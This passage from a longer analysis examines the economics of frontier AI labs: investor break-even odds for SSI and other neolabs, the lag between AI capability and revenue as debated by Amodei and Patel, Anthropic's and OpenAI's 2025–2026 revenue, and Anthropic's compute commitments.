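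Some of these assumptions tend to go wrong together. A laboratory that takes twelve years instead of eight has to raise more rounds of funding, which dilutes its early investors further. If success takes twelve years and dilution reduces their stake by 75 per cent, the break-even chance rises to 23 per cent. If success is also worth only $1 trillion, the break-even chance rises to 114 per cent, which means that even certain success would not justify the price.

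The formula also shows how much OpenAI's cap on returns raised the chance of success its first investors needed. At a price of $1 billion, with the other central values unchanged, success without the cap would have returned 2,500 times their money, so a 0.17 per cent chance would have been enough. With returns capped at 100 times their money, they needed a 4.3 per cent chance.

For SSI, the break-even chance was 0.9 per cent at its 2024 price of $5 billion. An investor who thought $5 billion was a fair price in 2024 and $32 billion was fair in 2025 had to believe that SSI's chances had improved about sixfold, or that the prize had grown. In the meantime, SSI had published no research that outsiders could check.

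### Paying now to invest later

Early investors may also gain a chance to invest more once they know more. In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a price agreed today. A real option applies the same idea to a business decision, as when a company pays for a small project now and decides later whether to pay for the large one.

Suppose a laboratory needs $100 million for research and then $900 million to turn the result into a business worth $5 billion. The research has a 10 per cent chance of working. Ignoring interest, an investor who commits the whole $1 billion at the start gets back $500 million on average, and so loses $500 million. An investor who pays for the research first, and the rest only if it works, spends $190 million on average for the same expected $500 million, so the right to stop turns an expected loss into an expected gain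 of $310 million.

OpenAI's history partly fits this pattern. In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) called Microsoft's first $1 billion "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI expected to need. Microsoft had increased its total investment to $13 billion by October 2024, after seeing what the technology could do.

But early investors in a start-up can rarely lock in the price of a later investment. An investor who bought 1 per cent of SSI for $50 million in 2024 would have had to pay about $320 million for another 1 per cent in 2025. Once good news is public, other investors push up the price, and the option to invest again loses most of its value. That option is worth much more to someone who learns the news early, as Nvidia did when it inspected SSI's research.

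Investors also need evidence that the research has failed before they stop funding it. SSI originally said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, so an outside investor could have waited years without a reason to stop or continue. Its plan to release a model earlier would give investors some evidence sooner. Waiting is also riskier than it is for the holder of an ordinary share option, because a laboratory that runs out of money closes, and a rival may build superintelligence first.

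Comparing these investments to options can also make ignorance look valuable. An option is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, because the holder benefits from good outcomes and can choose not to exercise the option after bad ones. Traders pricing share options can estimate uncertainty from past share prices. AGI has no past prices, so an investor can justify a higher price just by guessing a wider range of outcomes.

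### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody has measured the chance that SSI will succeed or what success would be worth. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, who put the worldwide value of AGI at $1.25 quadrillion to $71 quadrillion. Lovely calculated that Korinek's assumptions would make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. If SSI could become worth that much, its break-even chance of success would be 0.9 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent if success is worth $5 trillion. Investors have no evidence to show which figure is closer to SSI's real chance. If success is worth $5 trillion and the real chance is 0.9 per cent, $32 billion is about six times too much to pay for the company.

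Investors can answer that every early investment involves guessing, and that they are judging people more than probabilities. They can also point to OpenAI, whose valuation rose from $1 billion to $1.25 trillion in under eight years, and to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which is also worth more than $1 trillion. These companies show that a research laboratory can become enormously valuable, but they are weaker evidence for SSI's plan, because both grew by selling products before they reached AGI by OpenAI's own definition. Investors also know about them because they succeeded. SSI's investors paid 32 times what Khosla paid.

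Investing in many companies reduces risk only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If a fund buys twenty companies that each have an independent 5.5 per cent chance of success, it has a 68 per cent chance of at least one succeeding. If all twenty depend on the same scientific idea being right, there is a 5.5 per cent chance that they all succeed and a 94.5 per cent chance that the fund loses everything. The average return is the same in both cases, but the risk is far higher in the second.

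Many neolabs share such an idea. Mint reported in January 2026 that a large group of leading researchers thought models like ChatGPT and Claude had effectively reached a dead end, which would give laboratories with new methods an opening. A dead end looks less likely now. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A new method could still be cheaper or better, but the established companies are still improving.

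SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI and Humans& have a combined valuation of about $84 billion. If their only possible return were a $5 trillion prize that just one company could win, then under the central assumptions the four would need a combined 14.5 per cent chance of winning it ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to justify that valuation. The required chance is lower if they can also earn money from ordinary products, as Thinking Machines already does.

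### Whether investors would keep the gains

A laboratory could build AGI and still disappoint its shareholders, because competitors might match it within months and force prices down, or other businesses might take most of the profit. Hindustan Times points out that when AI helps design a drug, much of the value tends to go to the company that runs the trials and sells the medicine.

Governments might also tax the gains heavily or take control of the technology. If shareholders kept half of the $5 trillion, the chance of success needed to break even would double to 11 per cent. Altman suggested that investors should not expect to keep everything. He said OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything its technology could ever reach, and that it would not be acceptable for one group to have it all. The 2019 cap reflected that view by limiting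 investors' returns in the contract.

The donation notice raises a more basic doubt about whether money would still matter. If AGI made most goods very cheap, an extra billion dollars might buy little that its owner wanted. But land and other scarce things would still have a price, and people who had lost their wages to AI might value investment income more than they do now. Shares are also legal claims, which are worth something only if courts enforce them and whoever controls the technology obeys the courts. Shares would be worth nothing to investors killed in a catastrophe caused by AGI.

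These dangers threaten every asset, as investors can point out, but they reduce the expected payoff from SSI more than that from an index fund, which holds shares across the whole market. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds AGI within eight years, and that shares keep their value in only half of those cases. An index fund pays in full if AGI does not arrive, so it loses a quarter of its expected payoff. SSI pays only if AGI does arrive, so it loses half. SSI's break-even chance would therefore rise from 5.5 per cent to about 8.3 per cent.

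### Selling before AGI arrives

Investors can sell their shares before AGI arrives, which is the easiest way to avoid doubts about the role of money afterwards. A fund that bought SSI shares at the $5 billion valuation could have recovered roughly all its money in 2025 by selling a sixth of them and kept the rest, if it had found a buyer and SSI had allowed the sale.

A fund might buy shares at a price it thinks too high for the long term if it expects to sell them to another investor for more. That expectation doesn't make the price right, because the next buyer also needs a reason to pay more. The company's progress since the last sale may be a good reason. Without one, early investors profit at the expense of later ones, and the return to investors as a group still depends on what the company eventually earns.

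A larger company might also buy the laboratory for its people or for a useful discovery. If Flapping Airplanes found a way to train models much more cheaply, it would be valuable to a company that spends billions on computing, even if it never built AGI. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* described early rounds of $100 million or $200 million as a way to "lock in" a team of five to ten top researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta could hire them.

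Investors can break even with a lower chance of AGI if the company might be sold. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a larger company will buy SSI for $32 billion after two years. At a required return of 20 per cent, that possibility is worth $6.7 billion today. The possible returns from AGI then need to cover only the other $25.3 billion of SSI's valuation, so the break-even chance of AGI falls from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent.

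But researchers can leave without anyone buying their company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft quickly hired him and Brockman, as Aprill and colleagues describe, although both soon returned. A third of the team at Thinking Machines has left, some for Meta, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). Investors were nevertheless preparing to value Thinking Machines at more than three times its previous price, so they must have come to expect far more from its products or its remaining researchers.

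## How long revenue lags behind capability

An investor who plans to hold shares in a frontier AI company has to estimate when AI will be able to do a kind of work and when customers will pay for it at scale. The time between the two is the revenue lag. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, the same profits are worth 36 per cent less if the lag is five years instead of one.

### Amodei's estimate

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated the lag in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei prefers to talk about a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in intellect and can do the work people do on computers. His hunch, which he put at about 50/50, was that it would arrive within one to three years, and he was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive within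 ten. He expected trillions of dollars in revenue to follow one or two years later, or five at most.

Adding the longest of those periods together puts trillions in AI revenue in early 2034. Amodei nevertheless found it hard to imagine that revenue would not reach the trillions before 2030, so he must think it unlikely that the technology will arrive late and customers will also be slow to adopt it. In the slowest case he found plausible, AI revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, the geniuses arrive that year, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions.

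Amodei's reasons for expecting a lag come mostly from selling to large companies. A programmer at a start-up can begin using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, immediately. At a big company, lawyers have to approve it, the security team has to check it, and the executives who agreed to spend $50 million have to explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will use it. He said such companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but were still many months behind start-ups.

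Medicine takes longer. An AI might invent a drug quickly, but a company still has to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. Amodei noted that even the Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone. He would add another year or two for robots.

Amodei pictures AI models' capabilities and their adoption both growing fast, with adoption lagging behind. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead, and he said it could go bankrupt if it based those orders on capabilities, because revenue follows adoption.

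### Patel's objection

Patel thought people were using slow adoption as an excuse for models that couldn't yet do the job. Companies hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and risky, and he argued that an AI as good as a person should be easier to adopt. A new employee needs months to learn how a company works, while an AI could read all the company's messages and files in minutes. A company that was happy with one AI worker could also hire a thousand identical copies.

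He also argued that a country of geniuses would not have to wait for cautious customers. If a bank or a drug company didn't want to use them, they could start a competing company.

This works better in some industries than others. A software company run by AI could sell to the public within days, but a drug company run by AI would still have to wait for its trials. Patel also suggested that an AI company could set its geniuses to work on AI research. That could be the most valuable use for them, but it produces a better model instead of immediate sales, so it doesn't remove the revenue lag.

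Patel thinks the revenue is missing because models don't learn on the job. When he used them for simple tasks such as choosing clips from a transcript, they did about a seven-out-of-ten job but didn't improve with feedback as an employee would. Amodei replied that a model can take in a lot of material at once, which is a weaker form of the same learning, and that this might be enough to earn trillions.

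Anthropic's experience gives Patel some support. Its engineers can use the newest models without a procurement process, yet Amodei estimated in February that coding models were speeding up their work by only 15 to 20 per cent overall. Slow purchasing can't explain why the gain was so small. But he had put it at about 5 per cent six months earlier, so the gain was growing quickly. By September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Amodei calls the share of code a weak measure, because engineers also plan, test and manage the work.

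### Two essays from Sequoia

Within about a month, Sequoia Capital published two essays that disagree about the timing of AGI. In *AI in 2026* (2025), the partner David Cahn predicted a "Year of Delays" for data centres and for AGI, which he said the new consensus placed in the 2030s at the earliest. He expected companies and consumers to keep adopting AI anyway. In January 2026, his colleagues Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declared in their essay *2026* that AGI was already here, loosely defining it as an AI that can figure things out.

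Their evidence was a new kind of agent that can work on a task for a long time and correct its own mistakes. They relied on a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human expert, and had found that this length was doubling about every seven months.

Grady and Huang thought agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes. An eight-hour day is sixteen times as long, or four doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 28 months and leads to the middle of 2028. They gave 2028 as the date for a day's work, 2034 for a year's and 2037 for a century's.

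The forecast dates depend on the success rate required. *Advice for a (young) investigator* (2025), a talk published by CBMM, an MIT research centre, extended a similar trend and projected that AI could complete a day's work with a 50 per cent chance of success in early 2027, and with a higher chance perhaps in 2028.

Whether an agent saves a customer money depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose a day of skilled work costs $800, an agent charges $50 to attempt it, and a person needs half a day, or $400, to check the result and must redo the whole job if it is wrong. At a 50 per cent success rate, the average cost is $50 + $400 + $400 = $850, which is more than the work costs without the agent. At 90 per cent, the average falls to $530. Revenue can therefore stay low while METR's measure rises, then increase suddenly once using the agent, including checking and rework, costs less than having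 a person do the job.

Agents improved faster than Grady and Huang expected. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although "often" is a lower standard than "reliably". Anthropic's revenue also rose steeply, led by its programming tool. But Grady and Huang's claim that AGI had arrived is little help in predicting when trillions in revenue would follow, because Amodei counts his one to five years from a much more capable system. In February he said that AI had not yet reached AGI.

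Cahn was right about adoption, at least for the leading companies, and partly right about data centres. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors customers wanted more than its computing power could supply, but that shortage might only mean that demand grew faster than anyone could build. The consensus Cahn described about AGI didn't last. He had cited Patel's podcast interviews as the moment when expectations moved to the 2030s, but by November 2026 Patel himself expected superintelligence by 2030.

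Sequoia has a direct interest in such forecasts. It co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026).

### Two ways to state Anthropic's revenue

Any estimate of the lag needs a reliable revenue figure, but two sources give very different figures for Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Amodei told Patel that revenue had gone from $1 billion to $9 billion or $10 billion that year. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) cites $4.59 billion from the prospectus.

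Amodei was giving run rates, as he made clear later in the interview when he called the $10 billion "annualized". The prospectus gives recognised revenue, which is the amount a company can count as earned during the period under accounting rules.

If revenue grows smoothly by a factor of G over a year, then

recognised revenue = run rate at the end of the year × (1 − 1/G) / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a company that doubles in a year, recognised revenue is 72 per cent of the final run rate. For one that grows tenfold, it is only 39 per cent, so a run rate of $10 billion goes with about $3.9 billion of recognised revenue. Anthropic recognised somewhat more than that because its growth came early. Its run rate had already reached $4 billion by July 2025.

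The same applies to 2024. Amodei said revenue grew from $100 million to $1 billion that year, but the 1,089 per cent growth Mint reported for 2025 implies that Anthropic recognised only about $390 million in 2024.

People often confuse annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025) listed $20 billion as OpenAI's projected revenue for 2025, but elsewhere described it as an annualised figure for the end of the year. OpenAI expected revenue of about $13 billion for the year.

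### Anthropic's growth by quarter

The table shows Anthropic's recognised revenue. The first figure comes from Hindustan Times (2026), the early 2026 figure from Fortune (2026), and the last two from Financial Express. The other three follow from the half-year, nine-month and annual totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38bn | – |
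| April to June 2025 | $0.78bn | 109% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38bn | 76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.05bn | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73bn | 131% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56bn | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96bn | 47% |

Anthropic first told shareholders that revenue grew about 45 per cent in the third quarter, and the final figure was 47 per cent. That was a third of the previous quarter's rate. The increase in dollars was also smaller, at $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. But growth had been just as slow at the end of 2025, and the rate then almost tripled, so one weak quarter doesn't show that the boom is ending. If revenue kept growing 47 per cent a quarter, it would still be 4.7 times as large after a year. In February Amodei had guessed that the tenfold growth would "bend" somewhat in 2026.

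The slowdown has several possible causes, with different implications for the lag. Hindustan Times reported that companies were limiting what their engineers spent on AI, that large customers such as Meta and Microsoft were pushing staff towards in-house tools, and that OpenAI's rival product was gaining users quickly. Mowshowitz blamed models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, and mentioned claims that business is seasonally slow in the third quarter. If customers were reaching the limit of what AI was worth to them, Amodei's second curve would be flattening.

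Anthropic's filing points to a shortage of computing power instead. The company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, which a company with too few customers wouldn't normally do. But both Anthropic and OpenAI have cut prices on some models, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*, and sellers with more customers than they can serve have little reason to do that. Capacity was probably short for the most popular models, while other models faced strong competition.

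Even with the slowdown, Anthropic has far exceeded its own forecasts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that the company expected a run rate of up to about $26 billion in 2026. The run rate passed $30 billion in April and reached $81 billion by the end of October. Anthropic had expected to become profitable in 2028, but it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then returned to a loss in the third.

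To grow tenfold again in 2026, the run rate would have to rise from $9 billion to $90 billion. It grew by about 10 per cent a month between May and October, and at that pace it would pass $90 billion in December. Mowshowitz quoted someone who had bet against tenfold growth and, after the third-quarter figures, gave himself about a 30 per cent chance of winning.

### OpenAI's projections

OpenAI's revenue forecasts became more ambitious. In 2024 it expected annual revenue of $100 billion in 2029. By September 2025 it had told investors it could reach that in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI projects sales of $100 billion by 2028*. Two months later Altman said it might reach $100 billion in 2027, as The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI* (2025) reported.

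OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 50 per cent more than in the second, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook. That implies an outlook of a little over $60 billion.

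If OpenAI's annualised revenue stays at $50 billion for the rest of the year and it earned about $6 billion in the first quarter, its revenue for 2026 will be roughly $35 billion. Revenue would then have to almost triple to reach $100 billion in 2027, Altman's date. Reaching it in 2028 would take growth of about 70 per cent a year, and reaching it in 2029, the original date, would take about 42 per cent. The newest forecast therefore looks doubtful, though the older ones still look possible.

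OpenAI's figures also show that revenue from existing ChatGPT users can respond to a new model within weeks. Sales surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September but later stalled, which people familiar with the matter blamed largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. A newer model may not increase revenue if customers see little reason to use it more.

Anthropic's revenue is hard to compare with OpenAI's because, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes what cloud resellers keep, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic spent 19 per cent of its revenue on sales, marketing and distribution in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that went to cloud partners and the share stayed the same in the third quarter, excluding it would leave Anthropic with about $13.7 billion in revenue for that quarter, still well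 above OpenAI's.

OpenAI also calculates annualised revenue differently, by combining active subscriptions with a projection of recent usage. Its $50 billion and Anthropic's $81 billion are therefore not quite the same measure.

### How companies adopt AI

Surveys from 2025 suggested a long lag. Jacobs cited a June McKinsey report in which eight in ten companies using AI had seen no substantial gain in profit. He also cited a survey by the venture firm Menlo Ventures in which only about 3 per cent of consumers paid for AI. Cahn observed that big companies were struggling to build AI systems in-house. These findings predate the agents that drove revenue in 2026, so they are better evidence about the first chatbots than about current products.

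Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September 2026, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue had grown about thirteenfold over the same twelve months. If the retention figure covers all customers, those earlier customers account for about nine-thirteenths of revenue, or 70 per cent, and new customers for the rest.

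Most of the growth therefore came from existing customers using much more of Claude. That fits Amodei's description of a company that approves a product and then spreads it through its departments. It could also fit Patel's view, because the models improved during the same year and customers may have been waiting for that. About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over the year, and this concentration is a risk because Anthropic's growth would suffer if a few of the largest switched to their own models.

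### What Patel and Erdil expect

In a November 2026 essay quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, Patel predicted that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He expects AI systems to speed up AI research and so overcome their own weaknesses. But he hadn't changed his mind about current models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said it was naive to look at GPT-6 and expect it to automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic learning abilities.

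Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he put the chance that AI will improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and his co-founder estimated that AGI was about three decades away.

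Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates of 2030 and 2040 suggest, because Erdil's date is for full automation, which includes physical work. Patel's date matters more to an investor in a company that sells software for office work, and Erdil's to an investor in robots.

Erdil is also the lead author of *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI. In the model, investment pays for more computing power. Together with better algorithms, this lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Expanding too quickly raises costs, so investors spread their spending over time. The delay in GATE therefore comes mainly from the time needed to build capacity, rather than the time customers take to adopt AI, which is the main cause in Amodei's account. Anthropic's shortage of computing power in 2026 looks more like the delay in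 GATE.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Amodei's forecast of trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030 is the easiest to check. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. The table shows when their combined rate would reach $1 trillion a year.

| Revenue multiplies each year by | Date of $1 trillion a year |
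|---|---|
| 1.5 | Early 2032 |
| 2 | Late 2029 |
| 3 | Second half of 2028 |
| 5 | Start of 2028 |
| 10 | Second half of 2027 |

Revenue has to roughly double every year to reach $1 trillion in time, and multiply by about 2.4 every year to reach $2 trillion, the minimum that "trillions" could mean. Other AI companies' sales would bring the dates forward. Both companies are growing much faster than this over a full year, but OpenAI's flat autumn shows that growth can stop quickly.

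The other views make predictions that investors can check too.

| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Trillions in revenue within five years of a country of geniuses | Such a system exists for five years and revenue is still in the billions |
| Patel | AI spreads quickly once it can learn on the job | AI learns as well as a new employee, but companies take years to use it |
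| Cahn | Adoption keeps rising even if AGI is delayed | Customers cut their total spending on AI while AGI remains distant |
| Grady and Huang | Agents reliably complete a year's work by 2034 | Task length stops doubling for several years |
| Erdil | By the end of 2027, AI can beat any game on the Steam store and robots fold laundry at about human speed | AI still fails at many games, or robots remain much slower than people |
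| GATE | Computing capacity limits how fast automation spreads | AI companies have large amounts of unused capacity while AI could do much more work |

Comparing small and large companies would help settle the argument between Amodei and Patel. Total revenue can't, because both expect it to be very large by about 2030. If start-ups gain a lot from a new model in its first month and large companies gain as much from the same model a year later, customers are causing the delay, as Amodei believes. If start-ups also gain little until a better model comes out, Patel is right that the model was the problem.

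## Buying computing power before the revenue arrives

A data centre takes a year or two to build, so an AI company has to decide how much computing power to buy before it knows how much customers will use. If it orders too little, it may lose customers to a competitor, and if it orders too much, it still has to pay for the excess. An investor who expects AGI too early can hold the shares and wait, but a company that signed contracts based on the same forecast may run out of money before AGI arrives.

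### Amodei's bankruptcy arithmetic

Dario Amodei gave an example of this risk in his February 2026 interview with Patel. Anthropic began the year with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, which had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could prepare by ordering $1 trillion a year of computing power from the end of 2027, which would cost $5 trillion over the five years Amodei assumed.

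If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the annual computing bill. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt even with $800 billion in revenue. The table shows revenue minus computing costs, ignoring salaries and other expenses.

| Revenue multiplies each year by | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Left after $100bn of computing | Left after $300bn | Left after $1tn |
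|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $90bn | –$10bn | –$210bn | –$910bn |
| 5 | $250bn | $150bn | –$50bn | –$750bn |
| 8.9 | $800bn | $700bn | $500bn | –$200bn |
| 10 | $1tn | $900bn | $700bn | $0 |

Amodei concluded that Anthropic could afford to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, but not trillions. Spending at that level would let the company profit from very fast growth, though not from the full tenfold rate.

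The $800 billion case is the weakest part of his argument, because a company whose revenue had grown eightyfold in two years could probably find investors to cover part of a $200 billion gap, or sell some spare capacity. A gap of $750 billion a year would be much harder to cover, since it is more than five times all the capital Anthropic had raised by June 2026. Spare capacity would also be hard to sell if AGI came late, because rivals that had made the same mistake would be selling theirs.

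Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, so the first year of tenfold growth nearly happened. An order for computing power based on a second year of tenfold growth would still look disastrous, because if the run rate keeps growing by 10 per cent a month, as it did between May and October, it will be about $310 billion at the end of 2027.

### Profit as a forecasting error

Amodei also described a simplified AI company that spends $100 billion a year on computing. It uses half to train new models and half to serve customers, and each dollar spent serving customers supports $3 of revenue. Revenue is therefore $150 billion and profit is $50 billion.

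The company has to commit to $100 billion of computing before it knows what demand will be. If demand is half what it expected, serving customers takes only $25 billion of that computing, the other $75 billion goes to research, and the company loses $25 billion. If demand is 40 per cent higher than expected, serving customers takes $70 billion and profit rises to $110 billion, but only $30 billion of computing is left for research.

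| Demand compared with forecast | Revenue | Computing for customers | Computing for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | $75bn | $25bn | $75bn | –$25bn |
| One-third smaller | $100bn | $33bn | $67bn | $0 |
| As forecast | $150bn | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| 40 per cent larger | $210bn | $70bn | $30bn | $110bn |
| Twice as large | $300bn | $100bn | $0 | $200bn |

The computing bill is the same in every row, so each extra dollar of revenue adds a dollar of profit. Amodei therefore expects an AI company to make unusually large profits when it has underestimated demand and losses when it has badly overestimated it, rather than to lose money for years and then turn profitable for good. A company that has a very profitable year by giving all its computing to customers will also have no new model to sell them later.

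In this model, a company that forecasts correctly makes a profit if its gross margin on serving customers exceeds the share of its computing that it uses for research. In the example, serving costs $1 of every $3 earned, so the margin is 67 per cent, and research takes 50 per cent of the computing.

### Testing the profit model

Amodei chose half as a round number for the share of computing power spent on research. A company that did no research would fall behind, and one that did only research would have no revenue to buy more computing power. He also argued that research has diminishing returns, so raising its share from 50 to 70 per cent would improve the next model only slightly.

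Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent to paying customers. But Anthropic's gross margin was also higher than in the example, at 85 per cent, so it met Amodei's condition.

Anthropic still didn't make much money, because it also had to pay for staff, marketing and cloud partners' fees, which the example leaves out. In the third quarter, computing took 58 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and its operating margin was minus 3 per cent, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The other costs must have taken about 45 per cent of revenue.

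OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030*. At that margin, the company in Amodei's example would bring in only $75 billion in revenue from the $50 billion it spends on serving, and would lose $25 billion even if its forecast were perfect.

Rapid growth can cause losses too. In a second example, Amodei imagined a model that cost $1 billion to train last year and this year earns $4 billion, with serving costs of $1 billion. The model makes a profit of $2 billion. But the company is spending $10 billion this year to train the next one, so it loses $7 billion even though it forecast demand correctly. Research takes 91 per cent of this year's computing. Amodei's claim that correct forecasts bring profits therefore applies only once training budgets stop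 multiplying.

Anthropic's third quarter also fits the model badly. The shortage of computing power should have raised the company's profit at the expense of research. Instead it made a loss, probably in part because it spent $5 billion, about half of its computing bill, on expensive short-term capacity. Underestimating demand can be expensive if a company buys short-term capacity to cover the shortage.

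Competition could also reduce margins. If rivals forced the company in the first example to cut its prices by a third, it would need $75 billion of computing to earn the same $150 billion, leaving $25 billion for research.

Amodei expects AI to resemble cloud computing, where high entry costs have left three or four large companies with moderate profits. He referred to the Cournot model from economics, in which a few companies each decide how much to produce. Each company holds back somewhat, because producing more lowers the price of everything it sells. For n equal companies with identical products,

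margin = 1 / (n × e)

where e is the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1 per cent. With three companies, the margin is 33 per cent if e is 1 and 17 per cent if e is 2. Neither would pay for research that takes half of all computing. Investors who hope that lower prices will increase total spending on AI are assuming that e is above 1, which makes high margins harder to sustain.

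Amodei answered that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, so their makers can charge more than this formula implies. Patel replied that the margin depends on staying ahead, and that a company that stopped training would keep it for perhaps two months. Anthropic says it has so far cut prices without reducing its margins. Tom's Hardware reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, a saving Anthropic attributed to a lower price and greater efficiency.

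### How much to order

Patel thought Anthropic should be buying far more. Amodei answered that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of computing starting in mid-2027, and that a company that ordered that much would go bankrupt if the "country of geniuses" arrived a year later than that. Patel replied that if the geniuses were one to three years away, Anthropic should still want $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Amodei said the whole industry was on course for trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. Patel took Anthropic's more modest orders as a sign that AI worth trillions of dollars a year was further off than Amodei said.

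Small orders of computing power are weaker evidence of Amodei's beliefs than Patel suggested. If a dollar of computing earns $3 when customers use it, an extra dollar is worth ordering on average as long as the chance that they will use it is better than one in three. Anthropic is much more cautious than that. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Anthropic gives up some expected profit to avoid a small chance of ruin, which a company could reasonably do even if it believed AGI was close.

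### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing power in future years, and the buyer often has to pay even if it doesn't use the power. Published totals of Anthropic's commitments in the autumn of 2026 ranged from about $450 billion to $900.9 billion, mainly because they came from different dates and counted different things.

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September, used a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The $518 billion covers deals with six suppliers: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Elon Musk's xAI ($84.5 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and AMD ($20 billion). By the public filing in October, the xAI deal had grown by $36 billion, and the Google and Microsoft deals by a combined $17 billion. The filing also listed $86 billion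 of deals with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more capacity on Google's chips. These amounts add up to the $782 billion to $807 billion that Tom's Hardware reports.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a lower figure of at least $475 billion, which covers only cloud deals and leaves out the equipment leased from Broadcom. The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion, which Mowshowitz quotes, also covers only cloud deals.

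Anthropic published its own total in a filing on 2 November. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reported the figure as $895.4 billion, and the company raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) says the larger figure includes $451.2 billion of expected payments on leases that had not started by the end of September, as well as contracts signed after that date. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed dollar amounts. If Anthropic pays that too, it will spend more than $1 trillion by 2045.

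| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $518bn | Deals with six suppliers in a confidential draft | CNA |
| 26 October | $475bn | Cloud deals only | Kahn |
| 26 October | $782bn to $807bn | All the deals named in the public filing, including maximums and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
| 2 November | $895.4bn | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases | National Law Review |
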